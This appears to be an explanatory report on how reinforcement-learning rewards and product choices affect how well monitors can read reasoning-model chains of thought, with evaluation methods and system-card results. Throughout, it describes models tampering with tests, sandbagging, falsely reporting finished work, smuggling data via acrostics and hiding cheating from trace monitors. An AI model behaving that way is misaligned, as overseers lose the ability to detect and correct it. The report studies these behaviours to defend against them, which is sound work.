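# How training and product choices put pressure on AI reasoning traces

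## What reasoning traces are and how training shapes them

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This writing is the reasoning trace, which most papers call the chain of thought, or CoT. On a competition maths problem, the trace may run to thousands of words of attempts, checks and abandoned ideas, and the answer after it may be a single number. Examples of reasoning models include OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

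Traces matter for safety because models often write down what they are about to do, including things nobody wanted them to do. A monitor, usually a second language model, can read the trace and flag a plan to cheat on a task or plant a bug. Monitorability is how well a monitor that reads the trace can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects what actually determined the answer. A trace can leave out a good deal of that and still reveal a plan. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading traces can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone, but researchers across the industry worry that changes in training could take away this advantage.

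### What training rewards

Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning (RL). The model tries many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training changes the model so that highly scored attempts become more likely. The grader can be a program that compares the answer with a known solution, or a reward model trained on preference judgements to score answers.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, described DeepSeek's training in enough detail to follow it step by step. The prompt for their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, asked for the reasoning first and the answer second, each inside its own markers. The model produced 16 attempts at each question. A program checked each final answer (for code, it ran test cases) and also checked the format. The training algorithm then compared the reward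 $r_i$ of each attempt with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving the format score aside). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A$ is about +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. The same $A$ applies to the tokens of the trace and the tokens of the answer, so reasoning that tends to come before right answers becomes more common even though nobody graded it.

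This training raised the model's score on a 2024 American maths competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps without being told to. It also made its traces hard to read by mixing English and Chinese within a single trace, which the reward did not discourage.

When the grader doesn't score the trace, the trace can contain statements that would lower the reward if they appeared in the answer. Suppose two attempts at a coding task rig the tests with the same patch. If the grader only runs the tests, both attempts get the same reward, even if one trace contains the words "Let's hack". Training therefore doesn't discourage the admission, and if spelling out the plan helps the model find the patch, training will reinforce it. If the admission appeared in the final answer, a reward model that reads the answer would probably penalise it. *Chain of Thought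 Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares traces to a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way to an output. Training shapes both only through their contribution to a well-rewarded answer, so both can contain an intent to misbehave that the model has been trained not to show in its outputs.

Even a reward that doesn't remove the admission does nothing to protect it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes this as transfer learning, in which something learned for one task is reused for another. The model learns to write traces that lead to high-reward answers, but the monitor uses those traces for a different task, predicting behaviour. Ordinary training need not preserve a distinction that matters only to the monitor.

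### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues offered two reasons why traces are informative about a model's reasoning. Sometimes a model cannot do the task without writing its reasoning down (necessity), and sometimes it could do the task without this but tends to write its reasoning down anyway (propensity).

Language models have to write out some of their reasoning because of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. A transformer produces one token at a time, and for each token it passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Later tokens can draw on what the layers computed for earlier ones, but information returns to the bottom of the stack only through the token the model has just written, which becomes part of the next input. A computation with more sequential steps than the stack allows therefore has to pass through the text.

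Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantified this argument by measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of basic operations that a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, counting tokens as readable, they calculated an upper bound of $11322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. At the maximum context of 131,072 tokens, the second term adds only 340. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, the depth grows in proportion to $T$. These are bounds on how much unwritten reasoning could happen, and a model may do much less.

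That guarantee doesn't hold for easy tasks. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct traces from small open models, corrupted one step, removed everything after it and had the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning puzzles. Most of that rise came from the difficulty of the task and very little from the type of corruption. A small model with reasoning training let fewer errors through on every task, and its error rate varied less between tasks. When an error didn't spread, the model may have ignored the written step, or it may have read the step and corrected it. The measured share of each depended heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt. Still, the written steps constrained the answer more as the tasks got harder, as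 we would expect if the model needs written reasoning for harder tasks.

Propensity is a habit that, until recently, looked hard to change. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, along with a study in which researchers told models to alter their traces, for instance by answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. GPT-5.2 used the banned word "XOR", noted the mistake in its trace, and then used the word four more times.

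Results for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra remove much of that reassurance. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, which draws on OpenAI's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model), reports that Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. These figures measure what a model can do when instructed, and a model that can rewrite its trace may not do so unprompted. But OpenAI also found that, at the highest reasoning settings, some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no trace. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as reporting that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models on OpenAI's standard evaluations.

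Both supports seem to be weakening. Pachocki and OpenAI colleagues reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better base models and some architecture changes improve what a model can do without a trace, which weakens necessity. (A base model is the model before any reasoning training, and "better" here means that it predicts text more accurately.) RL and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its trace, which weakens propensity. The March study, however, had found that RL on tasks with checkable answers cut control by more than a factor of ten. The kind of RL may explain the difference, but it would be unwise to assume that more RL pushes control in either direction. Pachocki and his colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

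### What happened when OpenAI penalised the trace

Most later work on this subject builds on an experiment in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues. They gave a reasoning model coding tasks in which it had to make a set of tests pass, and found that another model, GPT-4o, was good at spotting from the trace when it subverted the tests instead. They then trained an agent that lost reward whenever its trace triggered a monitor. The agent could avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it, and training led to both. It cheated less than an unpenalised agent and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one example, the trace discusses which files might be at fault, and the agent then rewrites a test so that it passes trivially. The monitor read only the trace,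 so one that also checked the code would have been harder to fool. Baker and colleagues concluded that light pressure might produce better-behaved models but that developers would struggle to tell when the hiding begins, and they advised against strong pressure on the traces of leading models. This outcome, in which the trace changes to hide a behaviour that continues, is usually called obfuscation.

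### Four threats to monitorability

A monitor penalty is only one of the things that can degrade a trace. Korbak and colleagues sorted the threats into four.

Drift may occur when a model undergoes large amounts of RL and nothing pulls its trace back towards ordinary language. Models write readable traces because they first learned from human text, but a reward for correct answers does nothing to keep the traces readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of languages is a mild case. Drift need not affect necessity or propensity, so people may be unable to follow a trace even when the model depends on it and writes freely in it. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, and that nobody knows how much this hampers monitors.

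Direct supervision means computing a reward from the trace itself. The monitor penalty is one example, and Korbak and colleagues also include rewards for shorter traces, valid steps, a certain style and the absence of offensive content. All of these mainly affect propensity, meaning what the model tends to write when it has a choice. Some direct supervision may still be worth using. Korbak and colleagues say that process supervision, which rewards or corrects the steps of the reasoning, might make models reason more safely. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, advises developers not to train traces to "look nice", other things being equal, but it also allows that the benefits of process supervision may turn out to outweigh its drawbacks.

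Indirect pressure, in their sense, affects the trace even though no reward is computed from it. If a reward model scores polite answers higher, the trace may turn polite too, because the same network writes both. If the people who rate answers can see the traces, their opinion of the traces can influence their ratings, and through them a reward model that never receives a trace. More slowly, a developer who uses a monitor to find cheats and then closes the loopholes also selects, over many training runs, for the cheats that the monitor misses. Here too, the harm is to propensity.

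New architectures could remove the necessity of reasoning in words, which Korbak called probably the most worrying of the four. A model that passes hidden states to itself instead of words could reason at length and leave nothing to read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found that opaque serial depth has grown only slowly across openly available models, but that such designs could greatly increase it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before writing a token. Sheffield and colleagues quote the response of OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's present models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the change is small compared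 with what reasoning in hidden states would permit.

A low depth doesn't mean the trace can be trusted, though. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to exclude the effects of ordinary training after the base model, so a harsh length penalty doesn't change the depth even if the trace becomes illegible.

Korbak and colleagues count length and step rewards as direct supervision, because the developer computes them from the trace. But here, "indirect pressure" means every pressure on the trace other than a penalty for what a monitor finds in it, including rewards for length, steps and style. The definition is this broad because a developer can follow the advice of Baker and colleagues, never penalise a trace for what a monitor finds, and still do everything else on the list.

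### Where pressure can enter

The choices below mostly act on propensity. DeepSeek's recipe includes five of the six, which gives some idea of how ordinary they are.

- The inputs to the graders. Guo and colleagues gave their helpfulness grader only the final summary, so as to interfere less with the reasoning, but their harmlessness grader read the whole response, trace included.
- Rewards on the output. Even a grader that receives nothing but the answer can change the trace, an effect known as feedback spillover.
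- Length. A penalty or a cut-off favours shorter traces. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a cap of 32,768 tokens per attempt, and when the developers doubled it late in training, both the length of its responses and its performance jumped.
- Steps and style. To stop the mixing of languages in DeepSeek-R1, the developers rewarded the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language, at a slight cost in performance.
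- Training data. Before its RL, DeepSeek-R1 learned from thousands of example traces in a conversational, human-like style, and a model can pick up from such examples what a trace is supposed to leave out.
- Display to users. Once customers can read the raw trace, the developer has legal and reputational reasons to tidy it, which is why Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation for or against showing it.

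## Measuring monitorability before and after a change

Suppose a developer wants to add a length penalty to its next training run and needs to know whether a monitor will still be able to tell from the traces what the model is doing. To test this, the developer needs tasks on which it can work out what the model did without reading the trace. It can then run a monitor on the traces and count how often the monitor is right. Reading a few of the new traces isn't enough, because a trace that doesn't mention cheating could come from a model that behaved well or from one that cheated and left that out.

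In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues assembled a set of such tasks at OpenAI. The set's 13 evaluations cover 24 environments and come in three kinds.

### Three kinds of test

An intervention test changes one thing in the prompt and checks whether the model's answers shift. In one such test, the model diagnoses a patient from case notes. In the control arm it sees only the notes, and in the intervention arm it also sees the patient's own guess, which the researchers always set to the correct diagnosis. If the model gives that diagnosis more often with the guess, the guess must have caused the increase. The monitor then judges from the trace whether the guess influenced the answer. The researchers tell the monitor in both arms that the model saw the guess (falsely in the control arm), so that what the monitor sees differs only in the model's own text.

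A process test uses problems with only a few known routes to the answer. One problem asks for the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres in the laboratory before it decays, given its average lifetime. Human experts listed three routes, each using a named concept from relativity, such as the Lorentz factor. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly took one of them, so the monitor should be able to find one in the trace. The model could have found a fourth route, although other experts checked each list for omissions.

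In an outcome-property test, a monitor reads the trace and predicts something that can be checked from the output. For example, a coding task may require a running time that no legitimate program can reach, so if the tests pass, the model must have tampered with them. In one trace, the model considered interfering with the clock and noted that this was arguably cheating. In another case, the trace contained nothing like this, but the model hacked the tests and told the user that it had implemented the fix.

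Several of the tests, such as physics problems, involve no misbehaviour, so researchers can still use them when a model rarely or never cheats. OpenAI calls it an open question how well such neutral tests predict failures in real use.

The monitor can be given the trace alone, the actions and answers alone, or both. The trace-only score is the best one for detecting damage to the trace, because a monitor given both may keep scoring well by relying on the actions and answers. The score from actions and answers alone shows how well a developer could still monitor the model if its traces became useless.

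### Scoring the monitor

The suite's main score is called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.9 give 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. Flagging cases by coin toss scores 0.25. In process tests, the researchers fix the TNR at 1 because no cases clearly lack the behaviour, since even a wrong answer may come from a valid route plus an arithmetic slip.

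More familiar scores such as F1 would mislead in a before-and-after comparison, because they depend on how often the model misbehaves, and training changes that. F1 combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct. If half of the attempts are cheats, a monitor with a TPR and a TNR of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.99 and a g-mean² of 0.98. If one in a hundred is a cheat, the g-mean² is still 0.98, but the F1 falls to about 0.66 because half of the monitor's flags are now false alarms. A training change that removed most of the cheating would therefore look like a loss of monitorability if judged by F1.

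Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers an intervention, such as a hint, caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines an intervention-caused answer as one that would not have occurred without the intervention, but a single run with the intervention can't show what the model would have answered without it. Guan and colleagues therefore estimate the minimum share of answers that the intervention caused. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time by guessing and 85% of the time when a hint points to it. The hint added 60 percentage points, so it caused at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the answers that matched the hint. A monitor that flags 71% of those answers gets the maximum sensitivity score.

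That can be too lenient. If the model in this example follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint caused 94% of the answers that match it, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those without being penalized. The leniency disappears when the model almost never picks the hinted option by itself, which is a reason to prefer open-ended questions to multiple choice and to check that the base rate hasn't changed between checkpoints.

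Another measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), compares an observer's accuracy in predicting the model's behaviour with the trace, $a_{\text{cot}}$, and without it, $a_{\text{no}}$:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

If the observer is right 60% of the time from the prompt alone and 80% with the trace, NSG is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the trace removed half the observer's errors. If the trace misleads the observer and accuracy drops to 50%, NSG is −0.25.

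G-mean² and NSG can give different results for the same trace. If a task is so tempting that a monitor can predict from the prompt alone whether a model will cheat, with a TPR and a TNR of 0.9, g-mean² is 0.81 and would stay there even if training emptied the trace. NSG would then be 0, because the trace would add nothing to what the monitor can infer from the prompt. But NSG depends on accuracy, which causes a problem with rare behaviour that g-mean² avoids. If the model cheats 2% of the time, an observer who always predicts honesty is right 98% of the time, and each further percentage point of accuracy moves NSG by 0.5. Some of the evidence on length training is reported in NSG, and those figures are not interchangeable with g-mean² scores.

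### Checkpoints and a control run

With tests and a score in hand, the comparison goes like this:

1. Save a checkpoint (a copy of the model at one point in training) before the change, and run the suite on it.
2. Train one copy from that checkpoint with the change.
3. Train another copy from the same checkpoint, on the same data and for as many steps, without the change.
4. Score all three with the same monitor, the same monitor prompt and the same sampling settings.

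The monitor has to stay the same for both measurements because monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the trace. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes faithful traces in French for a monitor that can't read French. If a developer upgrades its monitor between the two measurements, the upgrade can hide a decline in the traces. All of the monitors Guan and colleagues used were OpenAI models, which may also have been better at reading traces from other OpenAI models.

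Developers will be tempted to skip the control run because it is expensive, but without it they can miss the harm a change does. Suppose the monitorability score rises from 0.50 to 0.55 during training with a length penalty. If it reaches 0.62 in the control run, which omits the penalty, then the penalty lowered the final score by 0.07.

Plain RL can move the score by this much. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small open models with rewards only for correct answers and correct format. Training on a mixture of maths, code, science and instruction-following tasks raised g-mean² by 0.15 on average in the first 300 steps, and by another 0.09 in the next 500. Training on maths alone raised it by 0.11, then lowered it by 0.04. Training on science alone raised it by 0.06 and then left it unchanged, and in the larger model it made traces much less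 monitorable on code. The early gains come from the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, so noise alone would produce some of them. Even so, the runs differ enough to show that the choice of training tasks affects monitorability.

Settings a developer might consider incidental also mattered. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy maths problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. When the researchers raised the cap on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, its average fell from 0.36 to 0.29. A control run therefore has to use the same data, difficulty and length limits as the run it is compared with, except where one of these is the change being studied.

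Xiong and colleagues also found a reason to be suspicious of a rising score. As scores rose, the answer and the trace attended more to the prompt, and the answer attended less to the trace. A model that simply writes more about its prompt will do well on a test that plants something in the prompt. As a check, they altered the conclusion at the end of a trace and measured whether the model's answer changed with it. In the larger model, checkpoints that did well on g-mean² mostly did well on this check too. In the smaller model, the agreement varied a lot between subjects. A check like this seems worth adding whenever a training change appears to have improved monitorability.

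The score can also fall when monitorability has not. OpenAI's suite includes a test for sandbagging, which here means deliberately giving wrong answers. The prompt says that the model will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of certain dangerous subjects. During one large RL run, the score on this test appeared to drop. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, concluded that the model had nearly stopped sandbagging. Most of the remaining cases were questions on which the model happened to make more mistakes in the intervention arm, so their traces contained no plan for a monitor to find.

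To correct for this, they split the 30 samples in each arm, using 60% to decide whether the intervention had a real effect on a question and the other 40% to compute the score. This prevents the same chance fluctuation from both qualifying a question and inflating its result. After the correction, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about step 600 onwards, which is too few for a score under OpenAI's rules. The other kinds of test require at least three positive cases, which is a low bar.

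Guan and colleagues deliberately damaged some models to test whether the suite would detect it. They rewarded one, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability score fell sharply, at first because the traces became much shorter. The score kept falling after the length levelled off, with some traces reduced to a single filler word such as "Weasel". They penalised another model for mentioning any of three topics, one of which was reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Of the 13 evaluations, only the one with impossible coding tasks showed a drop, and it was small. The researchers suspect that those topics seldom came up in the training data.

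A developer who looked only at the average would have passed that second model. Reading the results test by test is safer, as is including at least one test that covers whatever the new reward might discourage the model from writing. Developers have also run before-and-after tests on models whose traces they had graded by accident, where nobody chose in advance what damage to cause.

### Trace length, model size and the amount of RL

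In OpenAI's results, the clearest pattern is that longer traces are easier to monitor. Raising a model's reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much it writes before answering) generally raised g-mean². But a trace can still fail to reveal simple misbehaviour. In one set of tasks, the tools are broken and the model misbehaves just by claiming to have finished. Guan and colleagues found that some of these traces contained no sign of the lie, probably because the model doesn't need to work out such a simple lie.

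OpenAI's result may be compatible with the finding of Xiong and colleagues that a higher length cap in training lowered the score. OpenAI varied how much a finished model writes, while Xiong and colleagues varied the cap during training. A model trained with a higher cap may ramble, but a given model may still reveal more when it writes more.

To test the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and gave them all RL on the same tasks. When it compared them at equal capability, a smaller model at high reasoning effort was usually easier to monitor than a larger one at low effort. Switching to the smaller model requires more computation per answer and loses a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The evidence is fairly thin, since OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit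 the trend.

OpenAI also measured monitorability during two of its large RL runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the traces. Guan and colleagues concluded that RL did not materially reduce monitorability at that scale, but stressed that they had only two runs. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar early rise and plateau in much smaller models.

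Because length matters so much, a before-and-after comparison should cover several effort settings and plot the score against trace length. The developer can then compare the two models at the same setting, which is what users and monitors will get, and at the same length, which helps locate the cause of any difference. If short traces are the problem, follow-up questions can partly help. OpenAI found that asking the model a question such as whether it had used the hint, then giving the monitor the reasoning trace from its reply, improved monitorability, most of all at low effort. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less.

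### What recent system cards report

In April 2026 OpenAI published most of the suite, and Guan and colleagues promised to report results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models for as long as trace monitoring remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. On 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor, and that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its trace.

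OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at medium effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every environment. Astra's traces were much shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When the two models' traces were longer and matched in length, the gap mostly closed on three tests, including the impossible coding tasks.

On two others it didn't. In the diagnosis test, the patient's guess shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like an independent medical argument for the same conclusion. The difference on the coding tasks was subtler. When traces were short, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described a similar workaround as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI attributed most of that gap to where the monitor drew its line, and said the wording isn't necessarily deliberate hiding, though it is consistent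 with more motivated reasoning.

The matched-length results offer little reassurance. They suggest that Astra's longer traces are mostly still informative, but a monitor in deployment has to work with the traces Astra actually writes, which tend to be shorter.

Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint. But Astra also scored better because it hid information badly in a test where both models had to smuggle out confidential figures. It usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image metadata. When the monitor could see everything, Astra still scored lower than Sol at most lengths.

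These results don't identify which training choice was responsible, because Astra and Sol differ in many ways and there is no control run that differs in only one. Part of the explanation may be that Astra relies less on its trace. In results that OpenAI included in the card, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that without a trace, Astra has a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

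The card also warns that these tests could overstate how monitorable a model is. When researchers asked Astra to be less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught fewer of its hacks. The same request made little difference to Sol. Astra couldn't make itself more monitorable on request, but a model wouldn't need that ability to get a misleadingly high score. If it recognised a test, it could write out its reasoning as usual there and write less everywhere else.

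OpenAI has separately studied how far models can control their reasoning traces when told to. This work gives early warning of models' capacity to hide their reasoning, but it can't replace tests of what ordinary traces reveal. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports that, across 12 models, the correlation between control and monitorability depended on the control task and monitorability test used.

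Monitorability did not recover in the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as finding it better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. He expects that such monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most, but grants that monitors reading both traces and actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts. Pachocki and his colleagues also expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. OpenAI said in the September card that it would not accept further degradation beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described evaluating monitorability during training as well as before deployment, which at least gives the company a chance to catch a decline while it can still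 change the training run.

### When acting on the findings becomes pressure

Baker and colleagues advised against penalising the trace when it reveals cheating, so the natural alternative is to repair the task. If the model can pass by editing the tests, for example, the developer can make them read-only. This puts no penalty on anything the model writes, but Korbak and colleagues still counted it among the indirect pressures, and some invented numbers show why.

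Suppose a training set contains 100 tasks with loopholes, and the model exploits all of them. It writes out its plan first in 60 tasks but not in the other 40. The developer's monitor reads the traces and flags the 60, and engineers repair those tasks. In the next run, only the 40 silent cheats still earn reward, so RL will reinforce cheating without writing out the plan. The monitor's flags drop from 60 to zero, which looks like complete success, although the model still cheats on 40 tasks.

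The same thing can happen when a team chooses between models. If two candidates cheat equally often and the team keeps the one flagged less often, it has kept the one whose traces reveal less of the cheating. If that model then writes training data for its successor, the successor's traces may also reveal less.

This pressure should be much weaker than a penalty, because a penalty acts on every flagged attempt, perhaps many thousands of times in a run, while a repair acts once per task. Repairs also removed 60% of the cheating in the example, and no sensible developer would leave known loopholes in place to keep its traces candid. It is hard to say how much the selection matters in practice. It probably depends on whether the silent cheats use the same loopholes as the others. If they do, a general repair, such as making all test files read-only, stops both. If engineers repair only the individual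 tasks that the monitor flagged, the silent cheats remain.

Developers should therefore look for loopholes in ways that don't depend on the trace, such as rerunning solutions against hidden tests or auditing a random sample of high-scoring attempts. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, which read a network's internal numbers, as the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring, and has a separate section on monitoring without encouraging obfuscation. Probes could find some cheats that the trace omits, although fixing only the cheats they find would favour those they miss.

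Developers can also keep a fixed set of tasks with known loopholes that they never repair or train on. The impossible coding tasks suit this purpose because the test results show how often the model cheated, regardless of what its trace contains. If the monitor flags a new model less often on these tasks because that model cheats less, the true positive rate should hold steady. If the true positive rate also falls, the new model has started to leave its cheating out of the trace.

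## Predicting which rewards will make traces misleading

Before-and-after tests can reveal damage only after the developer has paid for the training run. In 2026 Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict the damage from the rewards. They also wanted to explain why RL taught models to hide their reasoning in some earlier studies, while in others the traces stayed readable even though the rewards seemed to favour hiding.

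### Splitting the reward

Their method begins by splitting the total reward into two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{output}} + R_{\text{trace}}$$

The output reward depends only on the final output, for instance on whether a program passes its tests. The trace reward depends only on the text of the trace, as a monitor penalty does. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the trace reward affects which words the model writes while it reasons, and that the output reward affects the computation, because the model has to do whatever work leads to a high-scoring output. The two rewards conflict when a trace that accurately described that work couldn't score well.

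The rewards in some real training recipes are easy to divide into output rewards and trace rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo et al., 2025 preprint) gives the reward for the model's second RL stage as a sum of terms. On a maths problem, the term for a correct answer is an output reward, and the term for keeping to one language is a trace reward. DeepSeek's harmlessness grader is harder to classify because it gives the reasoning and the final summary a single score, and nobody can tell from it how much the trace contributed. A developer could estimate this by keeping the answer fixed, swapping in different traces and measuring how much the score changes.

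### Aligned, orthogonal and in conflict

Kaufmann and colleagues sort pairs of rewards into three categories.

Two rewards are **in conflict** if a trace that earns a high trace reward cannot describe the computation needed for a high output reward. One example is a coding agent that is penalized when a monitor flags cheating in its trace, like the one Baker and colleagues trained. If the agent passes the tests by tampering with them, an accurate trace lowers its reward. It can keep both rewards by tampering and writing about something else.

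They are **orthogonal** if a trace can earn a high trace reward and still describe that computation accurately. Suppose the trace reward is given for writing only in capitals. The agent can still write "I AM GOING TO HACK THE UNIT TESTS", so this reward shouldn't make the trace easier or harder to monitor.

They are **aligned** if writing a high-scoring trace forces the model to do computation that improves its output. Credit for sound reasoning steps is the standard example. The model has to work out a valid derivation to write one, and this makes a correct answer more likely. Kaufmann and colleagues expect such rewards to improve monitorability.

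The verdict depends heavily on which computation is "needed", and this can vary between tasks under the same pair of rewards. Suppose an agent can solve 70 of 100 coding tasks honestly and can pass the other 30 only by tampering. On the 70, an honest solution earns the full output reward, and the trace can describe it without triggering the monitor. The penalty may even steer the agent towards honest work on those tasks. On the other 30, the penalty conflicts with the output reward. This would explain why the agent that Baker and colleagues penalised became both more honest and better at hiding its cheating.

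A developer can remove a conflict by changing the output reward. For example, if engineers make the test files read-only, tampering earns no reward, so the agent no longer gains by leaving it out of the trace.

### The experiments

Kaufmann and colleagues tested their predictions in two settings. In the first, a model tracks a coin through a sequence of flips to work out its final state, while a monitor looks for reasoning about the coin. In the second, a model does a coding task that involves a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone could exploit later, and the monitor looks for reasoning about the backdoor. The researchers optimised models against different pairs of output and trace rewards, using both full RL and in-context RL, where the model generally sees its earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt and adjusts without any change to its weights.

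Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones. The results are stronger evidence that aligned rewards do no harm than that they help. The traces were probably already easy to monitor, leaving little room for improvement.

One of the conflicting rewards was a length penalty on the coin task. It pushed the model to use abbreviations that didn't show for certain what it was reasoning about. An ordinary trace might say that the coin starts heads up and that the first flip turns it to tails, while a shortened one might contain only "H T T H". The model may well need those letters to keep track, so the trace can be necessary for the answer and still be of little use to a monitor.

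A monitor that can interpret the abbreviations could still follow such a trace. "Describe" in the definitions therefore has to mean "describe in a way that this monitor can follow", and using a different monitor can change the conclusion.

The conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise than the others. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to language models' strong tendency to reason openly, which training has to overcome before a model writes one thing and computes another. They think this helps explain the earlier studies in which models had an incentive to hide their reasoning but did not learn to, because the pressure may have been too weak.

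*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of instructions that OpenAI published in March 2026, supports the same conclusion. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed rules about its trace 2.7% of the time and similar rules about its final output 61.9% of the time. But some of the rules, such as thinking only in capitals, are plainly orthogonal. A model that fails to follow such rules when instructed can still learn to follow them when rewarded, so a low score for following instructions is weak evidence about what RL could teach.

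Conflicting rewards are hard to optimise, so if a trace reward for a simple wording rule rises far more slowly than expected, it may be working against something the model needs to write. It would still be risky to rely heavily on this difficulty to keep traces from becoming misleading, because large training runs apply far more pressure than small experiments. GPT-6 Astra's much greater ability to control its trace on request is another reason for caution.

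Both settings are simple, and in each it is fairly clear what the model has to compute and what the monitor should find. Rewards in commercial training are harder to classify.

### Six rewards a developer might use

The table below applies Kaufmann and colleagues' definitions to six common kinds of trace reward. The verdicts are the judgements of this report's author, though Kaufmann and colleagues did class step supervision as aligned and the length penalty in their coin task as conflicting.

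| Reward on the trace | Likely verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard token limit | Orthogonal if generous, in conflict if tight | Conflict begins when the limit is shorter than the shortest trace the monitor could follow |
| One language only | Orthogonal | In conflict if the monitor can't read that language |
| Polite tone | Orthogonal for most behaviours | In conflict if the monitor looks for plans to exploit the user and the grader marks such plans down as rude |
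| Step correctness | Aligned if sound reasoning earns the output reward | In conflict if the best-paid route is a cheat or a guess that the step grader would mark down |
| No mention of a user's hint | In conflict if the hint helps the model answer | Orthogonal if the hint has no effect on the answer |
| Fixed format | Orthogonal | In conflict if the format has no place for part of the reasoning |

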